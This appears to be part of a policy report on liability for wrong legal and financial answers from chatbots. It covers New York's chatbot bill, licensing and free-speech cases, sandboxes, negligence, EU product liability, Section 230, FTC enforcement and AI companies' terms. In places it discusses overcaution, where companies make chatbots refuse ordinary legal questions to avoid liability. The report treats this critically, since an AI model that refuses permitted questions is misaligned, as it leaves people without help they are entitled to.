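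The licensing claim comes closer to protecting users, but the order the insurer wants could stop ChatGPT from giving correct legal answers in Illinois as well as wrong ones. Insurers, landlords and debt collectors usually have lawyers, so they would lose little. A policyholder whose insurer had wrongly rejected a claim might lose their only affordable help in challenging it. If Dela Torre had sued OpenAI herself, the court would have had to examine what ChatGPT told her, whether she reasonably relied on it and what she lost as a result. Such a claim would normally rest on negligence or product liability rather than licensing law.

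### New York's Senate Bill S7263

In April 2025, New York legislators introduced a bill specifically for chatbots, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025). The sponsors' memo cited warnings about chatbots posing as therapists, according to Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, but the bill also covered law, medicine, engineering and other professions. An amended version from May 2026, published by the New York State Senate, is much narrower.

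| | April 2025 version | May 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | A "proprietor": any person, business or public body that owns, operates or deploys a chatbot | An "operator": similar, but with no mention of public bodies |
| What the chatbot must not do | Give any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would be unlicensed practice if a person gave it | Impersonate a real or fictitious professional, if the operator knowingly permits it |
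| Who can take action | Anyone, for actual damages, plus legal fees if the violation was wilful | The attorney general, for a court order and penalties of up to $15,000 a day |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | Required, but no defence | Required, but no defence |
| Who is exempt | Developers that only license the technology | The same developers, and operators whose users deliberately got round the safeguards |

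**Proprietors and developers.** Under the New York bill, OpenAI would be the proprietor of ChatGPT because it runs the chatbot itself. If a tenants' charity built a housing chatbot on an OpenAI model, the charity would be the proprietor and OpenAI would be exempt. Oliver Roberts, a law professor who also runs an AI company, criticises this exemption in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026), because the developer often controls the model's training and safety features. He gives ChatGPT as an example of an exempt model, but OpenAI is exempt only when it licenses the technology to someone else. His criticism does apply to the charity, which would carry all the liability under the bill for a model it can test but can't retrain.

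The amended definition no longer mentions public bodies, which is odd because New York City's own chatbot gave some of the best-documented wrong legal answers.

**"Substantive" answers.** The original bill never defined this word. Suppose a New York landlord has kept a tenant's $2,000 deposit for 30 days without explanation. State law generally gives landlords 14 days to return the deposit or itemise deductions, and those who miss the deadline lose the right to keep any of it. A chatbot could state the 14-day rule, tell the tenant that this landlord has missed the deadline, or draft the court claim. Forrest and Caravello use a similar example to show how a conversation can move from general information towards legal advice. Stating the rule is probably safe and drafting the claim probably isn't, but it would be odd to make a company liable for telling the tenant that the deadline has passed,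 since that only requires comparing 30 days with 14.

The bill's list of professions also omits accountants, financial advisers and insurance agents. The original version could therefore cover a wrong answer about an eviction, but generally not one about a tax return or an investment.

Suppose the chatbot wrongly told the tenant that the landlord could keep the $2,000, and the tenant gave up. Under the original version, the tenant could sue for the money, but would have to prove that the answer amounted to practising law and caused the loss. The tenant could recover legal fees only if the violation was wilful. Few lawyers would take such a case for $2,000, so the right to sue would mainly help people with large losses or groups who had received the same wrong answer.

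The original version let any "person" sue, not just the chatbot's user. An insurer in the same position as Dela Torre's, or a landlord who had spent money fighting a tenant's AI-drafted claim, could have tried to sue under it. Limiting the right to users would have prevented such suits, but the amendment removed it for everyone and left enforcement to the attorney general.

Texas allowed the sale of legal software on condition that it carried a clear warning, whereas neither version of the New York bill accepts a notice as a defence. New York's approach fits the experiments on general warnings better. Both versions also require the notice to be at least as large as the largest text on the website. A committee of the New York State Bar Association objected in *Memorandum in Support* (2026) that this would often be impracticable and could conflict with accessibility standards.

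The change to impersonation matters most. Under the amended version, ChatGPT could tell the tenant to abandon a valid claim, and OpenAI would face no penalty as long as ChatGPT hadn't posed as a lawyer. The bill presumes that an operator knows a chatbot can't lawfully practise, but the operator is liable only if it knowingly allowed the impersonation. Nothing in the insurer's account suggests that ChatGPT claimed to be Dela Torre's lawyer. The amended bill would stop a real kind of deception, but consumer protection law already covers some of it. The Federal Trade Commission used existing powers against DoNotPay, which had advertised its service as a robot lawyer.

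The bill has made little progress since. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists its return to the Senate Rules Committee on 5 June 2026. Four days earlier, the Assembly's version had reached the final stage before a vote. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* doesn't include the bill among the AI measures that lawmakers passed before adjourning that week. The two-year session ends this month, so unless both houses pass the bill by then, the sponsors will have to introduce it again in January.

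Other states have been cautious too. According to the law firm Dechert, Virginia's HB 669 resembled New York's original bill and would also have let people sue, but a committee shelved it. New Hampshire's SB640 would cover every licensed profession but would not let individuals sue. The laws that have passed, in states such as Nevada and Illinois, mostly concern mental health. The New York committee recommended the same gradual approach, one profession at a time, although it supported the original bill overall.

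### Objections to a ban on legal answers

Critics of the original bill focused on its vague wording. Roberts asked whether a company "permits" an answer whenever its model produces one, or only if the company was careless or knew about it. Lawyers and courts have worked with vague definitions of legal practice for more than a century, as supporters could point out, but courts usually apply them to one person's conduct after the event. A chatbot's operator has to set limits in advance for millions of conversations, and the simplest safe limit is to refuse anything that looks like a legal question. Clark (2026) reports in *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* that the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 technology companies, argued that the bill would keep chatbots from providing even basic information. The association has an obvious interest, but its prediction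 is plausible.

Free speech is a harder legal problem. The most relevant case concerns human volunteers. Upsolve, a non-profit, wanted to train non-lawyers, including a Bronx pastor, to give free advice to New Yorkers sued over debts. The volunteers would help defendants fill in a simple official form that lists defences to tick. New York's rules prohibited this, so Upsolve and the pastor sued the state in 2022.

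A federal judge stopped the state from enforcing the rules against the programme, deciding that they restricted speech because of its content and probably failed the strictest constitutional test. In September 2025 an appeal court set that order aside. It agreed that the rules restricted the volunteers' speech, but held that they were neutral about its content and told the judge to apply a less demanding test. That test requires a state to have an important reason for its rule and not to burden substantially more speech than necessary.

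The appeal ruling makes New York's licensing rules easier to defend, but it doesn't settle whether the state can apply them to chatbots. Courts have not decided how far AI output counts as protected speech, and users could also argue that they have a right to receive information. A ban on all substantive legal answers would still be vulnerable to challenge, because it would block many correct answers to prevent the wrong ones. A ban on falsely claiming to be a lawyer should be much easier to defend, since states have long been able to punish fraud.

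The objection with the largest practical consequences is that people would lose help they can't replace. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans get no help or too little for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. *Prosecutorial Guidance and Non-Prosecution Policies*, from IAALS, a legal research institute at the University of Denver, adds that many people never look for help because they don't recognise their problem as a legal one. A chatbot can tell them that their problem is a legal one.

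This argument has limits. Someone who can't afford a lawyer also can't easily afford a penalty for citing invented cases, and their opponent may have to pay to answer dozens of hopeless motions. Nearly all the chatbot users in JUSTICE's survey also had other help with their disputes, and many would still have had it if the chatbot had refused to answer. These are reasons to improve the answers and refer people to advice services, but they don't justify stopping a chatbot from telling the tenant about the 14-day rule.

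Uneven enforcement could increase the harm to consumers. In a Thomson Reuters article, Damien Riehl, a lawyer who works on legal technology, asks whether regulators who won't pursue the largest AI companies will prosecute the makers of small legal-help tools that run on the same models. A small charity would probably withdraw its chatbot after one threatening letter. Its users might then switch to a general-purpose chatbot that nobody had tested on local housing law.

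### Authorised and supervised legal AI

Regulators can instead approve and supervise particular legal AI services. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims process. At launch, the firm charged as little as £2 for a polite reminder letter. Its system needs the client's approval for each step and doesn't propose case law, which removes the best-known source of invented citations. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work, and the firm must carry insurance.

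These conditions address several causes of loss. The firm handles only one kind of claim, so it can ask for the same essential facts every time, and clients have somewhere to complain. But Garfield's clients are businesses that are owed money, and a consumer who gets one of its letters and wants to know whether they owe the debt will probably ask ChatGPT.

Utah has run the best-known American trial of looser licensing rules. In 2020 its Supreme Court created a "sandbox" that let approved companies offer legal services the normal rules would have prohibited, provided they accepted supervision and regularly submitted data. The court's office looked for three kinds of harm to consumers: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to exercise their rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying a service they didn't need. The second category is especially useful because it includes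 people who wrongly conclude that they have no claim.

The early results were encouraging, with roughly one complaint of harm for every few thousand services. But a low complaint rate is weak evidence when customers can't tell that an answer is wrong. Suppose 5% of services contain a serious error, and one affected customer in 200 discovers it and complains:

complaints per service = 0.05 × 0.005 = 0.00025, or one in 4,000

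An error rate of 5% could therefore produce a complaint rate like Utah's. Having lawyers check random samples of the work is a much better way to find mistakes than counting complaints. Most services in the sandbox also involved lawyers or simpler software, so the results are weak evidence of how a language model would perform if it answered any question on its own.

Colorado has tried a lighter approach. ABA Journal reports that the state's Office of Attorney Regulation Counsel adopted a "nonprosecution policy", which gives low priority to prosecuting developers of legal-help tools for unauthorised practice. The ban itself remains, and the office notes in its public guidance, *Understanding Practice of Law* (2026), that the state's Supreme Court doesn't permit unlicensed people to practise law, especially where this may harm a client.

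A policy like this costs little and could encourage a charity to launch a housing chatbot. But it doesn't require anyone to check the chatbot's answers, and a regulator's decision not to prosecute can't stop a private lawsuit like the insurer's. A stronger version would protect developers only if they tested the tool on real local problems, had lawyers review a sample of conversations and published the error rate. This would give developers legal certainty and provide regulators and users with evidence they currently lack.

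Full licensing makes the most sense for services that, like Garfield, take on a defined job and charge for it. It would be much harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots, because their users can ask about any area of law in any state. A state could let those chatbots answer legal questions but require their makers to test them on common local problems, such as evictions and debt claims, and to correct serious errors. That would target wrong answers directly, which neither the century-old licensing statutes nor the amended New York bill does.

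## Who pays: liability, consumer protection law and AI companies' terms

A consumer who loses money because of a general-purpose chatbot's wrong answer has several possible legal claims, but each faces a serious obstacle. Courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, and product liability law mostly excludes such losses. Consumer protection agencies have found it easier to act against false advertising than against wrong answers. Someone misled by a bank's or insurer's own chatbot is in a much better position.

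The 58-year-old saver relied on a wrong answer, cashed in a whole pension pot in one tax year and paid about £4,900 too much. This case can illustrate where these claims succeed or fail. Suppose the saver kept a copy of the conversation.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

If a careless driver breaks someone's leg, the injured person can claim for lost wages as well as the injury. Courts are slower to compensate people who have lost only money, partly because careless words can reach any number of people. An accountant who gets the pension rule wrong might mislead 20 clients. A chatbot might give the same wrong answer to 50,000 savers:

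50,000 × £4,900 = £245 million

English courts make an exception when the defendant took responsibility for a statement and the claimant reasonably relied on it. The House of Lords recognised this exception in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency had lost about £17,000 after a bank vouched for one of its clients, but the agency lost the case because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility".

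No English court appears to have decided whether the maker of a general-purpose chatbot owes its users this kind of duty. Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, argues that it probably does if it markets the chatbot as an intelligent assistant. He relies on six questions the Supreme Court set out in *Manchester Building Society v Grant Thornton* (2021). In that case, auditors wrongly told a building society that it could use a certain accounting method, and the society lost about £33 million as a result. The court held the auditors responsible but halved the damages because the society had also been careless.

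| Question | Saver's claim against an AI company | Saver's claim against a pension provider with its own chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Can people claim for this kind of loss? | Only if the company took responsibility for the answer | Usually, since the chatbot speaks for the provider |
| Which risks did the defendant have to guard against? | Disputed | Wrong answers about its own pensions, at least |
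| Was it careless? | The saver needs evidence about design and testing | The same, but the FCA's rules provide a benchmark |
| Did the carelessness cause the loss? | Only if the saver would otherwise have spread the withdrawals | The same |
| Does the loss result from one of those risks? | Yes, if the duty covers tax answers | Yes |
| Is there a reason to reduce the damages? | Perhaps, if the saver ignored a clear warning | Less likely, since customers expect a firm to know its own product |

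Wong expects the second question to be the hardest, because the answer depends on what the company led users to expect.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, issued a statement on AI liability in July 2026. The statement isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. The taskforce concluded that businesses are likely to be liable if a chatbot they use gives consumers false information that causes harm, according to *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* by Vos (2026), the senior judge who chairs it. The pension provider would therefore probably have to pay, as Air Canada did. It could then try to recover some of the money from the model's maker, although their contract might prevent that.

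The taskforce was less encouraging about claims against AI companies. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, it thinks that someone who passes on AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its truth, probably isn't responsible for its accuracy. It also considers the makers of general-purpose models unlikely to be liable for harm from unforeseeable uses. This gives them less protection when chatbots answer questions about money, because millions of people ask such questions and one about pension tax is foreseeable.

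Proving carelessness would be difficult, and most of the evidence is in the company's files. The taskforce suggests focusing on the decisions that allowed the false statement, such as those about design and testing, rather than on the statement itself. The saver would have a good case if the company had known for months that its chatbot got this rule wrong and had done nothing, but would probably lose if the error was a rare slip in a well-tested system.

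Wong doubts that an individual would find it worthwhile to take OpenAI to court. The fees aren't the main problem in this example. A £4,900 claim is small enough for England's small claims procedure, in which the loser rarely pays the winner's legal costs, and court fees would come to roughly £550. If the saver would get those fees back by winning, the claim is worth bringing with a chance of success of only about 10%:

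£550 ÷ (£4,900 + £550) ≈ 10%

But losing could set a precedent that costs the AI company millions, so it would have good reason to hire expensive lawyers and ask the court to move the case to a costlier procedure.

### How far a disclaimer protects the company

A disclaimer defeated the claim in *Hedley Byrne*, but not in *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1989). Mrs Smith had bought a modest house after a surveyor, working for her lender, reported that it needed no essential repairs. He had missed an unsupported chimney, which later fell through the roof. His report denied any liability to her, but the House of Lords held that it would be unfair to let him rely on that disclaimer. She had indirectly paid for the report, and the surveyor knew that buyers like her usually relied on such reports instead of paying for their own.

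A chatbot user's position lies between these cases. Like Mrs Smith, the saver is an ordinary consumer who may not be able to afford separate advice. But a chatbot's maker hasn't inspected the saver's pension, and a free user has paid nothing. The law firm Shoosmiths advises organisations to make clear that their chatbots are AI and may be inaccurate. Wong argues that a service that charges for detailed advice shouldn't escape all responsibility through a general disclaimer, since a human adviser wouldn't.

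Even if the disclaimer doesn't remove the duty, a court can reduce the damages when users fail to protect their own interests. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes the taskforce's example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. The saver didn't know the answer was wrong, so a large reduction would be harder to justify. According to Enyo Law, the taskforce also thinks courts are less likely to blame non-commercial users than businesses.

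### Defective software in Europe

Product liability law lets people claim without proving carelessness, which would solve the saver's main problem. The EU's new directive, the European Parliament and Council's *liability for defective products* (2024), covers software, including AI systems that people use online, and companies can't contract out of it. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

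The new EU Product Liability Directive wouldn't help a French or German saver who lost money by following wrong AI advice. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used for professional purposes, but purely financial loss doesn't trigger liability by itself. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) gives the example of flawed investment software that reduces someone's assets. Under the directive, a family could claim the cost of recovering their files if a defective AI agent wiped their hard drive, but they couldn't claim anything if it gave them a wrong tax answer that cost them €5,000.

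Extending the directive to financial losses might not be enough to fix this, because the directive counts software, but not information, as a product, and a wrong tax answer looks a lot like information. The institute suggests asking whether the company supplies software as a tool for the user or uses the software to deliver a service. Under its criteria, a companion chatbot would clearly be a product. The institute also expects that causation will be hard to prove when AI output only prompted a person to make a harmful decision, which is how nearly all losses from bad advice occur.

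The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The withdrawal probably made little difference to savers who act on wrong AI advice, because the proposal's introductory text excluded cases in which AI only gave advice and a person then decided what to do.

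British product liability law also excludes purely financial loss, and the taskforce thinks the law is probably relevant only to AI built into physical products. American courts no longer rule out treating software as a product, but most states don't allow product liability claims for financial loss without injury or property damage.

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk, and it requires little of chatbots that answer consumers' questions about money or law. Chatbot providers must let users know they are dealing with AI. Makers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, and those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. These rules do not require a chatbot's answers, such as those about tax, to be correct.

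The Act does require accuracy from "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or help judges apply the law. A chatbot that explains a loan agreement or a tenant's rights isn't high-risk just because its subject is finance or law. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Liability Handover* (2026). The saver couldn't claim compensation directly under the Act, but the European Law Institute notes that a breach could support a negligence claim under national law.

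### American immunity for other people's content

If the saver were American and had read the wrong rule in a Reddit post, Section 230, a 1996 law, would normally protect Reddit. The law prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. A chatbot's answer is different because the company's own model generated it.

AI companies can argue that they didn't create an answer because it depends on the user's prompt and other people's text. The American Action Forum, a think tank, describes this argument and the reply that generative AI composes its output instead of just quoting websites. The reply is more convincing for the saver's conversation, since that answer wasn't on any website. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) said the protection "almost certainly" doesn't extend to AI-generated content, though no court had settled the matter.

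Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, discusses two March 2026 rulings that show where Section 230 protection may end. Both came in lawsuits against Meta over fraudulent investment adverts on Facebook. In the first, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence because Meta's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the wording of the adverts, but the plaintiffs still lost because federal securities law overrode their claims. The court accepted the defence in the second case, which focused on how Meta's algorithms had spread the adverts. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) similarly concludes that features which generate new output risk losing the protection.

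Techdirt reports that a Munich court held Google's AI Overviews to be Google's own content under German law and temporarily barred the company from repeating false claims about two publishers.

Even if Section 230 did not protect the company, an American saver would still need a valid claim. Courts have often refused to make publishers pay readers who relied on a mistake. In 1987, a New York court dismissed the claim of an investor who lost money after a Dow Jones news service failed to mention that some prices were in Canadian dollars, because an ordinary subscriber had no special relationship with the publisher. A chatbot that asks about someone's pension and answers them personally seems closer to an adviser than to a publisher. But the company could also argue that the constitutional right to free speech protects its output. According to Vos, American courts have ruled both ways on this.

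Several of the best-known American cases about false AI statements involve defamation. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that in July a Delaware judge let Robby Starbuck sue Google over false accusations by its chatbot Bard. The judge relied on ordinary defamation precedents at this early stage. Even if Starbuck wins, the result will do little for savers who lose money by believing false AI statements, because defamation law protects the people such statements are about.

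### False marketing and false answers

An AI company advertises dishonestly if it claims that its chatbot is as accurate on tax as a qualified accountant but has never tested this, even if the chatbot's answers are right. Wrong answers alone don't make a company's advertising dishonest.

| | The saver gets a right answer | The saver gets a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untested claim about accuracy | A regulator can act against the advert | A regulator can act, and the advert may help the saver's own claim |
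| No such claim | Nothing to complain about | The saver must usually rely on contract or negligence |

DoNotPay is the clearest example of a false marketing case. It sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company hadn't tested whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. Dechert reports that in January 2025, with the company's agreement, the FTC ordered it to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that its service operates like a human lawyer. The FTC didn't have to prove that any particular document was wrong or that anyone had lost a case because of one. That makes false marketing much easier to punish than false answers, but a company can avoid punishment by advertising more modestly without improving its product.

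The FTC can also act against unfair practices, which could in theory include giving wrong answers. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The experiments on overreliance would help with the second point, since people often fail to notice wrong answers. The third would be harder to prove for a general-purpose chatbot that helps most of its users. The FTC would have a stronger case against an AI company that knew about a costly error and refused to correct it, because the error benefits nobody.

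CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, a list that doesn't specifically mention wrong answers about money or law.

In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans misleading commercial practices, and the Competition and Markets Authority can fine companies that break the rules and require them to compensate consumers. The Act readily covers false claims about a chatbot's accuracy. It also readily covers a wrong answer from a pension provider's chatbot about the provider's own pension, because it applies to statements connected with promoting or supplying a product. A wrong answer about a pension from an AI company's chatbot is harder to bring under the Act, because the company isn't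 selling the pension. The authority could argue that the answers are the product and that the company misled people about their quality, but that case would again be mainly about marketing.

### What the AI companies' terms say

A paying user also has a contract with the AI company, and courts can generally award compensation for financial loss when a contract is broken. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires a business that supplies a service to use reasonable care and skill, and the business can't exclude this duty in its terms. It can limit the compensation it pays only if the limit is fair. The saver would still have to prove that the company was careless, but would have a better claim with a paid subscription than with a free account, because it is less clear that the Act covers free accounts.

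American users have less protection against these limits. OpenAI's 2025 terms for them capped its liability at $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's consumer terms that year had a similar cap based on six months of payments. For a user who lost $6,000, the maximum would have been:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Free account | $100 | $100 |
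| Subscription at $20 a month | $240 | $120 |

OpenAI's terms also required private arbitration for most disputes and barred users from suing as a group, unless they had opted out soon after joining. When the same wrong answer causes many people the same small loss, a group claim is often the only affordable way to recover it.

Since 29 October 2025, OpenAI's policies have prohibited using its services to provide "tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The insurer suing OpenAI in Illinois cites this change as evidence that the company knew people used ChatGPT for legal work and restricted that use only after the harm (Curtis-Ives 2026, *ChatGPT on trial*). The insurer also alleges that no such restriction existed before. But OpenAI's 2023 and 2024 policies had already barred developers from using its models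 for tailored legal or financial advice without a qualified person's review, so the change was smaller than the complaint suggests.

These policies restrict what people do with the chatbot more than what it writes. An OpenAI employee said after the October change that ChatGPT's behaviour remained the same, so a user could break the policy by asking for tailored legal advice and still get it. Anthropic's 2025 policy set requirements for businesses that built consumer products for legal, financial or insurance advice on its models. They had to have a qualified professional review the advice before it reached customers, and disclose that they used AI. These requirements didn't protect people who asked Claude directly for such advice.

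ChatGPT displays the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Such a notice may help OpenAI in court more than it helps users, because general warnings had little effect in experiments. A referral is more useful if it gives a reason and comes before the user acts. For instance, the chatbot could tell a saver to call MoneyHelper before withdrawing any money because a large withdrawal is difficult to reverse. Refusing to answer protects the company best but leaves the user's question unanswered.

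### Ways to place the cost

Governments could change who bears these losses in several ways.

| Option | Who pays | What it encourages | Likely effect on free access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The AI company, whenever a wrong answer causes a loss | Fewer errors, but also refusals on expensive subjects | Large reduction for tax, pensions and law |
| Duty of care | The AI company if it was careless, otherwise the user | Testing and correcting known errors | Small reduction |
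| Mandatory insurance | An insurer, if the AI company is liable | Whatever insurers check before setting the premium | Small companies may leave the market |
| Compensation scheme | All AI companies, through a levy | Little, unless the levy depends on error rates | Small reduction if the levy is low |

**Strict liability** would give the saver the best chance of getting the £4,900 back. But it makes the company pay for all the harm its answers cause when it receives very little of the benefit. Take the earlier example of 100 savers about to cash in their pots, and add 50 who plan to spread their withdrawals. The chatbot is again wrong 10% of the time and everyone acts on the answer. It saves 90 people £4,900 each and costs five people £4,900 each:

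total benefit = 90 × £4,900 = £441,000

total harm = 5 × £4,900 = £24,500

company's cost per conversation = £24,500 ÷ 150 ≈ £163

The savers as a group are £416,500 better off, but no company would answer questions for free if each answer cost it £163. Companies would refuse to answer, or charge so much that people might as well see an adviser. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to other people.

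**A duty of care** would make the company pay only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947:

careless if B < P × L

Here B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose an AI company could spend £50,000 on improving its pension tax answers and so prevent 30 losses a year of £4,900 each. The expected loss of £147,000 a year is more than the cost of preventing it, so under the formula a company that didn't spend the money would be careless. English courts weigh similar factors without using the formula.

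Legislators could make such a duty easier to enforce by defining some of the precautions. For example, they could require companies to test their AI's answers to common questions about tax, debt and legal deadlines, and make companies liable for any serious error they knew about and failed to correct within 30 days. People like the saver would get no compensation for a rare or newly discovered mistake, but companies would have little reason to refuse ordinary questions.

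Ramakrishnan would also let people claim for financial harm when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. That might cover an AI agent that defrauded someone, but probably not what looks like an honest mistake about pension tax. He separately proposes letting a jury hear a case without further proof of carelessness if the model clearly fell short of legitimate expectations of safety. If courts extended this to financial losses, the saver would no longer need to find evidence of a careless decision in the company's files.

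**Mandatory insurance** ensures that there is money to pay valid claims, but it doesn't make an AI company liable. If the company legally owes a saver nothing, its insurer owes nothing either. Insurance would matter most for small companies, which might otherwise go bankrupt after one widespread error. Such errors also make chatbots hard to insure, because thousands of people can claim at once. Claims Journal has reported growing interest among insurers in excluding AI risks from their policies.

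A compensation scheme could pay people without requiring them to prove that anyone was careless. As an invented example, if ten million people used chatbots for financial questions, and each year one in 2,000 had a valid claim, averaging £1,000, the claims would cost £5 million a year. Administration might add £1 million, so a levy to cover this would be 60p per user a year. Nobody has good enough data on losses to set a real levy.

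A flat levy wouldn't rise with each pension question a chatbot answered, so it would give the company no reason to refuse such questions, but also no reason to answer them correctly. Linking the levy to error rates in independent tests would help, as long as the tests also penalised unnecessary refusals. The scheme would need to check the whole conversation and the claimant's finances, because anyone could coax a chatbot into a wrong answer and then claim to have relied on it. The scheme also wouldn't help people who never discover their loss.

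Ramakrishnan warns that liability can discourage AI companies from investigating and disclosing risks. For example, if a company tests its pension answers and finds that 8% are wrong, a saver could use that result against it in court. The company could avoid creating this evidence by not testing. Requiring every large company to run the same tests and publish the results would remove this incentive.
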